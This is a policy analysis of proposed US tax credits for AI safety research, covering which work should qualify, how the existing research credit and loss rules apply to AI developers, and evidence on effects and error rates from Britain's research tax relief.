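In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the federal government's view that America is in an AI race with China. They argue that rules binding only American companies are not politically feasible, but that a tax incentive can "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." They estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That range may be too high for Anthropic, the developer that publishes the most about its safety spending. Anthropic says 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, which implies a ratio of about 16 to one.

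The article's abstract proposes three mechanisms: a credit for safety research, a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), also included a fourth, escalating tax penalties for companies that don't comply with safety standards. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes these penalties as surcharges on developers that create preventable risks, for instance by deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. The revenue would pay for independent research and better safety benchmarks.

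Recapture takes back credits already granted, so it applies only to developers that claimed them, and a developer that expects trouble can avoid the penalty by not claiming. The penalty is also capped at the amount of the credits. If a developer received $10 million in credits and its system then caused $1 billion of damage, recapture would cost it 1 percent of the damage. Surcharges could apply to every developer and could rise with the harm, but they would face the political resistance that the tax approach is supposed to avoid. Research funded by either would receive money only after something had gone wrong.

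Narotzki reports that the research credit proposed in the draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) would cover alignment research, interpretability, tests of resistance to attack and staff training in secure design. The credit would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. According to Arbel's summary page for the draft, the IRS would also require detailed documentation and build on its experience of judging research claims.

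### Paying customers to choose safer systems

The buyers' credit would work like a tax break for energy-efficient appliances. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a business choosing between two AI providers, only one of which has a safety certificate. Buying from the certified provider would earn the business a 10 percent tax credit on each token. Foreign developers would have the same reason as American ones to seek a certificate. Arbel points out that Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy incentives.

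Such a credit could be very expensive. If a developer had $10 billion of certified sales in America, its customers would receive $1 billion a year in credits. A 25 percent research credit would cost that much only if the developer spent $4 billion on safety research. The buyers' credit would also make AI cheaper to use, and Tsoy assumes that safety accidents grow in proportion to the number of tokens processed. On that assumption, if the credit raised total use by 15 percent, certified systems would need about 13 percent fewer accidents per token to keep the number of accidents constant.

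The certificate would also have to measure the right things. Arbel wants it to cover robustness to hostile inputs, safeguards against misuse, the interpretability of a model's reasoning and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. He concedes that nobody yet has a comprehensive set of criteria, so he proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed framework for the most advanced models, argues that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control or even biological and cyber capabilities. A certificate issued now would mostly cover ordinary failures, which customers already have some reason to avoid.

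### Arbel's case for rewards

Arbel's essay treats both credits as part of a wider approach he calls catalytic regulation, which uses rewards to encourage safety where governments would traditionally use mandates and penalties. He argues that it suits a deregulatory government and would help any future regulator. Developers don't yet know how to make their models reliably safe, so a law passed today would have few good standards to require. Practices that developers adopt to earn a reward could later become the standard of reasonable care that courts apply in negligence cases.

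He also suggests two rewards outside the tax system. The first is a "safety charter" that would give leading developers priority in government procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data. The second is prestige, for example a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public leaderboard for safety achievements. He cites an American quality award with no cash prize, whose benefits one official analysis estimated at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industry average. The lower injury rates are weak evidence for the programme's effect, since safer workplaces are more likely to join.

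Arbel says prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim. But he also reports that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer might rise on the safety leaderboard simply by building a more powerful model.

Arbel would reward developers for sharing safety methods by letting them patent the methods but requiring them to license the patents to everyone at modest royalties. This ties a developer's reward to the benefit others receive more closely than ARI's publication rule does, because the developer earns more when more rivals adopt its method. But the royalties would be difficult to collect, since the patent owner would have to find out what rivals do inside private training runs.

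Arbel thinks the whole package has "positive expected value, with little downside." That is too optimistic about the tax credits, which cost public money even when they change nothing and could speed up the race if they are loosely defined.

### Which work should qualify

A government gets most from a subsidy when the subsidised work benefits outsiders, brings the developer little gain and is not already required by law. The table applies these tests to six activities for which developers might claim a subsidy. The entries are judgements and often depend on the project.

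| Activity | Raises capability or sales? | Already required by law? | Benefits outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: explaining how a model reaches its answers | Possibly, by helping to fix faults | Rarely | Widely, if published |
| Preference training: steering a model towards answers people prefer | Yes, strongly | Rarely | New methods do; routine training much less |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | Sometimes | In the EU, for the most capable models | Yes, especially tests for catastrophic misuse |
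| Content filters: blocking harmful requests and answers | Often helps sales | Partly, for illegal material | Yes, for potential victims |
| Privacy compliance | Keeps the product on the market | Yes | Yes, but the law already secures this |
| Weight security: preventing theft of the model | Protects the developer's own asset | In the EU, for the most capable models | Yes, for victims of a thief's misuse |

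Interpretability passes these tests best, but a tax credit for developers may not be the best way to pay for it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities are particularly well suited to this research, because academics have good reasons to publish it and don't need the largest models to do it.

Preference training is the hardest kind of work to classify. The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had large spillovers, but developers now use it to make every new chatbot pleasant and useful. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on interpretability and catastrophic-risk testing and $200 million on preference training for its products. A 25 percent credit would cost $10 million if only the first kind of work qualified. It would cost $60 million if both did, and most of that would pay for product development.

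ARI's research areas are broad enough that a company could count product development and legal compliance under them. Preference training fits ARI's description of alignment as ensuring that AI systems "align with human values". Its human-AI collaboration category covers research on how people and AI can interact effectively, which could include much of the work of designing a chatbot. Data privacy research differs from complying with privacy law, but a company could present the same engineers' work as either.

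Developers would buy some weight security without a credit, and a credit should pay only for protection beyond that. ARI's publication rule also suits weight security badly, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. If the company redacts the account heavily, other developers learn little from it.

### Writing the definition into law

A closed list of eligible activities is the easiest rule to administer. The law might name tests for biological-weapons capability and hardware that protects model weights, and an inspector would check invoices and timesheets against the list. Developers would know in advance what they could claim. But a list goes out of date quickly. If Congress had written one in 2017, it could reasonably have included learning from human feedback, and within a few years the credit would have been subsidising the standard final stage of training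 a commercial chatbot.

Under a purpose test, work would instead qualify if its main aim was to reduce harm to people outside the company. This could cover methods that nobody had thought of when the law passed. The existing research credit also depends on the nature of the work, but its conditions are easier to check. According to the Compute Law Blog, a company must show that it experimented to resolve a technical uncertainty, and building a custom machine-learning model often qualifies. An inspector can look for records of the experiments, but would find it much harder to establish why a company ran an experiment that made its model both safer and more useful, particularly when the company writes the records. More paperwork would help only to a degree, because a company can give the wrong purpose even in a detailed breakdown, such as those the IRS will require on a new form for the research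 credit. Thomson Reuters reports that the form it replaces required little more than two simple entries from larger claimants.

Under expert pre-approval, a developer would describe each project before starting it, and specialists at an agency such as NIST would decide whether it qualified. This makes it harder to reclassify finished product work as safety research at the end of the year. The experts could also require a publication plan and reject projects that were mainly about capabilities. But pre-approval would cause delays and depend on scarce staff. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with AI companies for technical talent. The experts might also approve genuine safety research that the developer would have done without the credit.

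The best design is probably a short closed list of eligible work that is easy to separate from product development, with pre-approval for large research projects and no general test of purpose. This would exclude some valuable research, but a narrow credit that Congress can widen later is less dangerous than a broad one that subsidises the AI race from the start.

According to Faivre and Cen, one advantage of taxes is that governments can apply them to measurable activities without settling disputed definitions of AI. For example, a government can use utility meter readings to tax a data centre's electricity. A safety credit lacks this advantage because there is no comparable measure of how much of a developer's work is safety work.

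### Would developers game the credit?

Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and says his article with Eyal-Cohen includes attestation and audit rules for this problem. But he thinks developers would have little reason to cheat, because they already have all the money they can use for capability research. An elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into it would, in his view, be "economically irrational" and risk their reputations.

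As evidence, he says that OpenAI gave its superalignment team only 1 to 2 percent of its compute after promising 20 percent. He argues that OpenAI had enough money but chose to spend it on something else. His model for changing such choices is the tax credit for developing rare-disease drugs, because it drew rich pharmaceutical companies towards research they had neglected.

The argument reduces the concern about one kind of gaming. If chips and skilled staff limit a developer's capability research more than money does, a few million dollars from the tax authorities won't speed it up much, so the credit is less likely to accelerate the race.

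But relabelling doesn't require a developer to divert anything. Suppose a company already spends $100 million on preference training for its products. Its tax department reclassifies the work as alignment research, at a cost of $1 million in advice and paperwork, and claims a $25 million credit. The researchers' work doesn't change, and the company is $24 million better off. It has reason to do this however much money it has for capabilities. Researchers have measured such relabelling among Chinese companies claiming a tax break for high technology.

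Reputation is also a weak safeguard while claims are secret. American tax returns are confidential, so outsiders wouldn't normally know what a developer had called safety research. Congress could change this by making each claimant publish the amount it claimed in each category, alongside the research that the money supported. If a company reported $100 million of alignment research but only two short papers, other researchers could ask what else the money had paid for.

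## The American research credit and developers that owe no tax

ARI's credit would come on top of the research credit that American companies can already claim under section 41 of the federal tax code. Some leading AI developers may owe no tax for years, which would leave them nothing to set either credit against.

### What counts as research

*Internal Revenue Code § 41*, published by govinfo, requires a company to be trying to discover technological information that it intends to use in a new or improved product, process or piece of software. Substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. The law excludes foreign research, social science, work that someone else funds, routine quality testing and research after commercial production begins.

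A company can count the wages of people who do, directly supervise or directly support the research. It can also count what it pays to rent computers for the work, including cloud computing. If it hires a contractor, 65 percent of the fee counts, or 75 percent if the contractor is a non-profit research consortium working on behalf of at least two unrelated companies.

Computers that the company owns don't count towards the credit, because the law excludes equipment that loses value over time. Suppose a safety project needs $20 million of salaries and $80 million of computing. A developer that rents its chips can count the full $100 million, but one that uses its own data centre can count only the $20 million. Anthropic, which rents chips from Google, can therefore claim computing costs that Google can't claim when it runs the same experiment on its own chips.

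### Which safety work already qualifies

Developers can probably claim the existing credit for a good deal of safety work. Training the next model to resist manipulation improves its reliability, and so does attacking it before release to find and fix its weaknesses. Interpretability research should qualify when engineers use it to find faults in a product.

A claim for the credit gets weaker as the work moves away from the product. A developer that studies how neural networks represent ideas, with no product in mind, may struggle to show that it intends to use the results in its business. Research on how chatbots change people's political views looks like social science, which the credit excludes. Running the same evaluations on every new model looks like routine testing, which is also excluded, and monitoring a model after release may come too late to qualify. The work of an alignment team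 in London doesn't qualify because the credit excludes research done abroad.

So the existing credit suits the chatbot fix better than research whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. A new safety credit that used section 41's definitions would have the same bias. Congress has already made an exception for energy by giving companies a 20 percent credit on everything they pay to an energy research consortium for energy research, without requiring them to exceed a base amount. It could offer the same terms for a shared AI safety laboratory, which would give developers a reason to fund research whose results they can't keep to themselves.

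### How much the credit is worth

Under the regular method, the credit is 20 percent of qualifying research spending above a base amount. The base is a fixed percentage of the company's average revenue over the previous four years, but it can't be less than half of the current year's research spending. The credit therefore never exceeds 10 percent of that spending. A young developer with small past revenues will usually get the full 10 percent.

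A company can instead choose a simplified method, under which the credit is 14 percent of its qualifying research spending above half its average for the previous three years. If it had no qualifying spending in one of those years, the credit is 6 percent of the current year's total. A developer that spent $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion in the past three years and spends $10 billion now would get 14 percent of the amount above $2 billion, or $1.12 billion. If it had spent $10 billion every year, the credit would be $700 million.

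An extra dollar of research spending earns a company 14 cents of credit this year but reduces its later credits by about 7 cents in total, because it raises the base for the next three years. The company must also either subtract the credit from its research deduction or accept a smaller credit (Morgan Lewis, *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility*, 2025). At a 21 percent tax rate, either choice reduces the remaining 7 cents to about 5.5.

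ARI's 25 percent rate would bring the lasting subsidy on an extra dollar of safety research to about 31 cents if Congress did not adjust the new credit in the same way. For the two credits to total 25 percent, Congress would have to set the new one closer to 20 percent.

### When a company owes no tax

The research credit is one of the general business credits, which section 38 of the tax code caps together at roughly three quarters of a corporation's federal income tax. Matrix, the developer in Haykel's example, owes $210 million in tax and could use up to about $157 million of credits, so it could use its full $10 million.

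A company that owes no tax cannot use a credit that year. Under section 39, it can apply the credit to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years. The credit then expires, though the company may deduct any unused amount. The company must use its oldest credits first, so it would use a new safety credit only after any research credits it had already carried forward.

Past losses make companies wait even longer to use the credit. A company can carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. Suppose a developer with large past losses earns $1 billion. Before credits, it owes 21 percent tax on the remaining $200 million, or $42 million, and it can use credits to cancel about $32 million of that. Until its losses run out, it would need almost $8 billion of profit to use all of a $250 million credit.

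A change of ownership can further delay a company's use of its losses and credits. Sections 382 and 383 apply when large shareholders together raise their stake by more than 50 percentage points within about three years, which can happen through ordinary funding rounds as well as a takeover. After that, the company can use its old losses and credits only against a limited amount of income each year. The limit is the company's value just before the change multiplied by an interest rate that the IRS publishes.

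The rule mostly hurts small companies. At an assumed rate of 3.5 percent, a safety start-up worth $50 million could shelter $1.75 million of income a year. That allows at most $367,500 of credits a year, so the start-up would need about 14 years to use $5 million of them. Under the same formula, a developer worth $100 billion could use $735 million in credits a year.

Very young companies can avoid the wait by using part of the research credit against payroll taxes, which employers owe even when they make a loss. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §41*, the company must have annual receipts below $5 million and no receipts from before the latest five-year period, and it can use no more than $500,000 a year this way. This may help a small start-up that builds evaluation tools. It does not help Anthropic, which already had $41 million of revenue in 2023, two years after its founding, according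 to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

### How immediate deductions deepen tax losses

From 1954 until 2022, companies could deduct research costs in the year they incurred them, according to Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025). They then had to spread domestic costs over five years, until the July 2025 budget law restored the immediate deduction in a new section 174A. The deduction covers software development costs and applies to tax years that began after 2024, according to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025).

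A hypothetical developer has $10 billion of revenue, $6 billion of domestic research costs and $8 billion of other costs. Under the five-year rule, it could deduct only a tenth of its research costs in the first year, which left it with $1.4 billion of taxable income and a tax bill of $294 million. It could have used about $220 million of credits against that bill. Under section 174A, it deducts the whole $6 billion, reports a $4 billion loss and can't use any credits that year.

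The developer is still better off with the immediate deduction, because it pays no tax this year. But the larger the deduction, the longer the developer has to wait to use the credit. A company can still choose to spread the costs over at least 60 months, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §174A*. If this developer did so and again deducted a tenth in the first year, it would use its credits sooner but pay about $74 million in tax that it could have deferred.

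### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing show that its operating loss, the loss from running the business, grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah. The company has since come close to breaking even. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports operating income of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

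Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to its tax position. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $94.3 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's own value rose. The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion. Thezvi argues that Anthropic is in effect already profitable, and points to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

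Tax losses follow different rules from losses in a company's accounts. A company can generally deduct shares it gives employees at their value when the employees receive them. For a fast-growing company, that value can be far above the cost recorded in its accounts. Anthropic could therefore report an operating profit and still owe little or no federal income tax.

OpenAI is further from paying tax, but the evidence is weaker because it has not published accounts for a listing. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* cites investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, which showed an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. This excludes share-based pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Journal and are cited in 金融界's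 *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's operating loss as $20.92 billion, based on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI never filed those accounts publicly.

Google, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, make large profits from advertising, software and cloud services, so they can usually use a new credit to reduce tax they already owe, without waiting for AI to make money. Their deductions for research and data centres also lower that tax, however, and the section 38 cap still applies.

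### What a delayed credit is worth

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on qualifying safety research and earn a 25 percent credit of $250 million. A company like Google uses it at once. The other developer first owes enough tax in eight years. If it values future money at 10 percent less for each year of delay, the credit is worth

$250 million / 1.10⁸ ≈ $117 million

The effective rate is just under 12 percent, less than half of what the profitable company gets for the same work.

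A developer can wait nearly eight years after it becomes profitable before it can use a new safety credit. Suppose that a developer has $42 billion of past losses, roughly the total of the OpenAI figures for 2025 and the two quarters of 2026, and $3.3 billion of older research credits. If it earned $10 billion a year from next year, its losses would cancel 80 percent of its income for five years, and it could use only about $315 million of credits in each of them. It wouldn't reach the new safety credit until the seventh year.

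Anthropic's wait could be much shorter if its profits grow as quickly as its revenue has. With a two-year wait, the same credit would be worth $207 million, an effective rate of about 21 percent. Delay may also matter less to a company with plenty of cash. At a 5 percent discount rate, the credit would still be worth $169 million after an eight-year wait.

A non-refundable credit therefore favours established, profitable companies over newcomers, though how much depends on the newcomer. It helps non-profit safety laboratories least, because they normally pay no income tax on their research and so have no tax to set the credit against, now or over the next 20 years.

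### Paying developers that owe no tax

Haykel mentions cash refunds and sales of credits only in a footnote. For the $250 million credit, the table compares them with a larger payroll offset. It assumes annual discount rates of 10 percent for the developer and 4 percent for the government, which can borrow more cheaply.

| | Worth to the developer | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Use against income tax after eight years | $117 million | $183 million |
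| Cash refund now | $250 million | $250 million |
| Sale to another company at 92 cents on the dollar | $230 million | $250 million |
| Use against payroll tax with no annual limit | $232 million | $242 million |

Making the developer wait for the credit is poor value for public money. The government gives up $183 million in today's terms, but the incentive is worth only $117 million to the developer. That is 64 cents for each dollar of public cost, compared with a full dollar for a refund.

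But refunds are more exposed to fraud. A non-refundable credit is worthless to a company with no real profits, and the IRS has years to examine a loss-making company's claim before the company can use it. With a refund, a false claim can pay out immediately. During the pandemic, a refundable credit for employers that kept their staff attracted so many doubtful claims that the IRS stopped processing new ones in September 2023. Britain's research relief, which pays cash to some companies, has also had many incorrect claims. Based on the table's numbers, making developers wait to use the credit would be better value only if more than about 36 percent of refunds went to false claims, assuming that waiting prevented all fraud. This applies only to developers with a very long wait, and it ignores relabelling, which can happen under either system.

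Refunds also raise a question of fairness. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile. Congress might find it hard to justify giving such a company a refund, even if the refund gave it a better reason to do safety research.

If developers could sell their safety credits, private buyers would help check the claims. Section 6418 of the tax code already lets companies sell certain clean-energy credits for cash to an unrelated taxpayer. If the seller claimed too much, the buyer has to repay the excess and may owe a further 20 percent, so it has good reason to inspect the paperwork. But buyers would probably demand a larger discount on a safety credit, because safety research is harder to verify than wind power. If a $250 million credit sold at 80 cents on the dollar, the developer would receive $200 million, and the buyer,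 which could be a profitable rival, would keep $50 million of public money that did nothing for safety.

A larger payroll offset limits fraud in another way, because a shell company without employees has no payroll tax to cancel. Employers pay 6.2 percent Social Security tax on about the first $184,500 of each worker's wages in 2026, and 1.45 percent Medicare tax on all wages. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If all of them worked in America for $500,000 a year, Anthropic would owe about $99 million annually and could use a $250 million credit within three years. Non-profit laboratories pay these taxes too, so the offset could reach them, though Congress would have to replace the lost Social Security and Medicare revenue from general taxation.

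For most claimants, a payroll offset well above the current $500,000 limit looks like the best compromise. Large developers with small payrolls and huge computing bills would still have credits left over. Congress could refund those in cash, but only for pre-approved projects.

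## Britain's research tax relief: more research, and many wrong claims

A safety credit, even one paid in cash, is useful only if it leads developers to do research they would not have done anyway. Some of the best evidence on whether credits do this comes from Britain, which has given companies tax relief for research since 2000 and pays some loss-making ones in cash. Economists have found that the relief led smaller companies to do a lot of new research. The tax authority later found that about a quarter of the money paid to smaller companies went to claims that broke the rules.

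### Comparing firms on either side of a size limit

The relief let companies deduct more from their taxable income than they spent on research. From August 2008, a small or medium-sized firm could deduct £175 for every £100 of research, and a large firm £130. At a tax rate of 28 percent, the extra deduction saved the smaller firm £21 and the large one £8.40. Smaller firms without profits could take a cash payment instead, but large firms could not. The relief covered all of a firm's qualifying research, unlike the American credit, which covers only spending above a base.

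The government also roughly doubled the size limits for the more generous rate in 2008, raising the ceiling on a firm's assets from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) compared firms just below the new ceiling with firms just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Firms close to the ceiling are otherwise much alike, so if a gap in research opened up between the two groups after 2008, the relief probably caused it.

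Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked whether firms had shrunk their balance sheets to qualify, which would have made the comparison invalid. They sorted firms by their 2007 assets and found no unusual cluster just below €86 million. No other government programme used that ceiling, so another policy is unlikely to explain the gap. Their main sample contained 5,744 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million. They took research spending up to 2011 from confidential tax returns and counted patent applications up to 2015.

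### How much research the relief produced

From 2009 to 2011, firms just below the ceiling spent £63,387 a year more on research than firms just above it, a difference equal to about 86 percent of the average before the change (£73,977). The firms below the ceiling also each applied for about 0.05 more patents a year, equal to about 76 percent of the earlier average (0.066).

These figures understate the effect on firms that moved to the small-firm rate. A firm's sales, workforce and ownership also affected whether it qualified, so being below the asset ceiling raised its chance of getting that rate by only about 35 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that research rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent fall in its cost. Other studies typically find a rise of between 1 and 2 percent.

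The true figure could be well below 4. Most firms in the sample did no research, so the averages depend on the small number that did. The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) put the elasticity of research at about 2.6. In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020), research more than doubled and patents rose by about 60 percent. The 2022 version rules out an elasticity of research below 1.4 at the 5 percent significance level. All three versions find that the relief caused substantial new research.

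Nearly all of the extra research came from firms that were already doing research. The relief did not noticeably lead other firms to start. That is not a problem for an AI safety credit, because the main developers already do some safety research.

### Patents as a check on relabelling

Some of the increase in reported research could be other spending relabelled as research. Patents help to test this because relabelling a maintenance engineer's salary does not produce an invention. The British tax authority did not require claimants to have patents, so firms had no reason to file weak ones to support their claims.

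Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think it unlikely that firms used the tax savings to patent ideas they already had, because the increase in patents lasted until 2015 and patent quality did not fall. Applications to the European, American and Japanese patent offices, which cost more than applications at home, rose by at least as large a percentage as patents overall.

The patents are good evidence that much of the extra research was real, but they don't rule out some relabelling. Each additional patent came with about $3 million of additional reported research spending, and other studies estimate that a patent normally costs between $1 million and $5 million. If half of the extra spending had been relabelled, the real cost would have been $1.5 million per patent, which is still within the normal range.

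This check would be much weaker for AI safety research, because a developer that finds a better way to test a model may publish it or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also used patents to look for spillovers. They counted two firms as technological neighbours if most of their patents were in the same field and their patent portfolios were similar overall. In fields with up to 200 firms, when one firm did more research because of the relief, its neighbours also applied for more patents. Each neighbour's increase was about a fifth to two fifths of the increase at the firm itself, so several neighbours together could gain more than the firm that received the relief. The exact total is doubtful, because a modest error in the figure for each neighbour would add up across many of them.

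They found no measurable spillover in larger fields, possibly because one firm's work affects a large field too little to detect. Safety research at frontier developers is a small field by this standard. But a patent application eventually makes an invention public, while a tax credit without a publication rule would let developers keep their results private.

### Why large AI developers may respond less

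The relief had a clear effect only in industries where firms hold little cash compared with their capital. Firms struggle to borrow for research because banks can't easily judge whether it will succeed, and researchers can't serve as collateral. A firm short of cash may therefore have good projects it can't afford, and the relief pays for some of them. The 2008 financial crisis probably made this problem worse, although the relief's effects continued long after the crisis.

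Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that studies of other business subsidies in America, Spain, Israel, Italy and Ireland also found larger effects on smaller firms. They warn against applying their own estimates to large companies.

The leading AI developers are very different from the British firms that responded most to the tax relief. Anthropic has large cash reserves, and investors have so far been willing to cover OpenAI's losses, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason either company does not do more safety research.

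A credit could still change their decisions by making safety research cheaper than other uses of the same money. The table shows what would happen if a developer spending $500 million a year on safety research received a 20 percent credit on all of it. The government's return depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for such a company.

| Elasticity | Extra research | Cost of the credit | Extra research per dollar of credit |
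|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $59 million | $112 million | $0.53 |
| 1 | $125 million | $125 million | $1.00 |
| 2 | $281 million | $156 million | $1.80 |
| 4 | $721 million | $244 million | $2.95 |

For a developer with plenty of cash, the first two rows are more plausible than the last. The credit can still be worthwhile with a return below one dollar, because the research may benefit outsiders by far more than it costs. But in that case, a government able to choose good projects would get more research by paying for them directly.

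It would also be very hard to find out which row is right. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues needed thousands of similar firms on either side of a cutoff. There are only five or six frontier developers, so one chief executive's change of mind could have a larger effect than the credit.

The British results are more encouraging for small companies that build evaluation tools or study models from outside. These companies are more likely to have projects they can't finance, so a credit that pays them in cash should have a larger effect relative to its size.

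### How Britain discovered the wrong claims

After the period that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, the number of claims for the relief rose from 43,665 in 2015–16 to 89,300 in 2020–21, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, at first estimated that 3.6 percent of the money claimed in 2020–21 was lost to error and fraud.

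HMRC then began to inspect a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized firms in detail. Its estimate of fraud and error for 2020–21 rose to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. For the small-firm scheme alone, the estimate rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the results of a second random sample, covering 2021–22. About half of small firms' claims were at least partly wrong, and 30 percent were entirely wrong. Many of the mistakes were not deliberate. HMRC's term "error and fraud" covers everything from a misunderstanding of the rules to an invented project.

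The table shows HMRC's estimates of the share of relief lost to error and fraud. The 2022–23 figure is a revised estimate reported by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The figures for later years come from HMRC's 2026 annual report, as summarised by the accountancy firm Azets, and the last two are projections.

| Tax year | Small-firm scheme | Large-firm scheme | All research relief |
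|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | – | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | – | – | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 | – | – | 5.3% |
| 2025–26 | – | – | 5.3% |

The relief cost £8.0 billion in 2025–26, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), so a loss of 5.3 percent is still more than £400 million a year. The National Audit Office again qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts, partly because of the relief. Auditors have raised the problem every year since 2019–20, according to the tax information service Ross Martin.

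The low rate in the large-firm scheme is limited evidence that big AI developers would make few wrong claims. HMRC designed the random inspections for small and medium-sized firms, some of which claim under that scheme, so the figure is less certain for the largest companies. It could be too low, since HMRC's estimate for small firms rose a lot once inspectors checked claims at random.

### Claim agents

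Many small firms hire agents to prepare their claims, often in return for a share of the money. HMRC describes a typical case in which an agent persuades a restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 and the agent keeps £1,600. A year later, HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant has to repay the whole £4,000 with interest. HMRC wrote to about 7,500 care-home companies to warn them about such offers. It also considers childcare providers, personal trainers and pubs at risk.

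HMRC found slightly more wrong claims among those that specialist agents had helped to prepare than among other claims, according to notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. An agent paid by commission has a reason to claim too much, especially if the client has to repay the money. More than 90 percent of the claims that HMRC considered fraudulent or suspicious used a nominee bank account, which allowed someone other than the claimant to receive the payment.

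A large AI developer employs its own tax lawyers and is unlikely to be fooled by an agent. But it could pay an outside adviser a share of any extra credit the adviser finds, which would create the same incentive. Congress could prevent this by banning such fees for safety claims.

### What Britain changed

Before August 2023, about half of claimants sent HMRC no explanation of their research. Claimants must now describe it on a form and name a responsible company officer and any advisers who helped. Some companies must also tell HMRC in advance that they intend to claim. Since April 2024, HMRC has paid most of the money directly to the company instead of to its agent.

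HMRC also increased its staff working on research claims from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500. In 2023–24 it checked 17 percent of claims, and 77 percent of those checks led to a correction. HMRC identified £441 million of wrongly claimed relief that year, but the average check took 246 days. In April 2024 the government merged the small-firm and large-firm schemes but kept more generous support for smaller firms that spend heavily on research.

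Another reform, advance assurance, would prevent some disputes by letting a company describe its project to HMRC and learn whether the work qualifies before claiming. HMRC planned to pilot a new version of this service for small firms in spring 2026, according to rdclaim's *The compliance landscape in 2026*, an anonymous adviser's guide. Advance assurance would probably work better for an AI safety credit than for the British relief, because an agency could examine every large project if only a few developers were claiming, whereas HMRC received about 61,000 claims in 2023–24.

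Honest claimants may have lost out as error and fraud fell. Ingham's *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (2026) reports that the number of claims fell by 17 percent in 2024–25, and small firms' claims by almost 20 percent. In a survey described in Ingham's *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (2026), 60 percent of small and medium-sized firms said they had cut research since the crackdown began. Firms have an interest in saying this, and some of what they cut may never have qualified as research. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) had already warned that stricter enforcement should not hurt genuine claims.

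Other figures suggest that many of the missing claims were weak. When the number of claims first fell, in 2022–23, HMRC found that value dropped most among claims based on less than £20,000 of spending. Falls were also steepest in the arts and hospitality, where HMRC expects little research. Total spending on qualifying research rose by 7 percent to £51 billion in 2024–25, and large companies' spending rose by 14 percent, according to London Loves Business' *UK business R&D spending climbs to £51bn as companies increase investment*. These totals don't show whether small firms with genuine projects gave up.

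### Research per pound of relief

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that between 2006 and 2011 the small-firm scheme cost £302 million a year and produced £992 million of extra research. The large-firm scheme cost £660 million and produced £1,258 million. Together, the schemes produced about £2.30 of extra research for each pound of tax forgone. The paper gives an overall ratio of 1.3, which fits these totals only if the public cost is first subtracted from the extra research.

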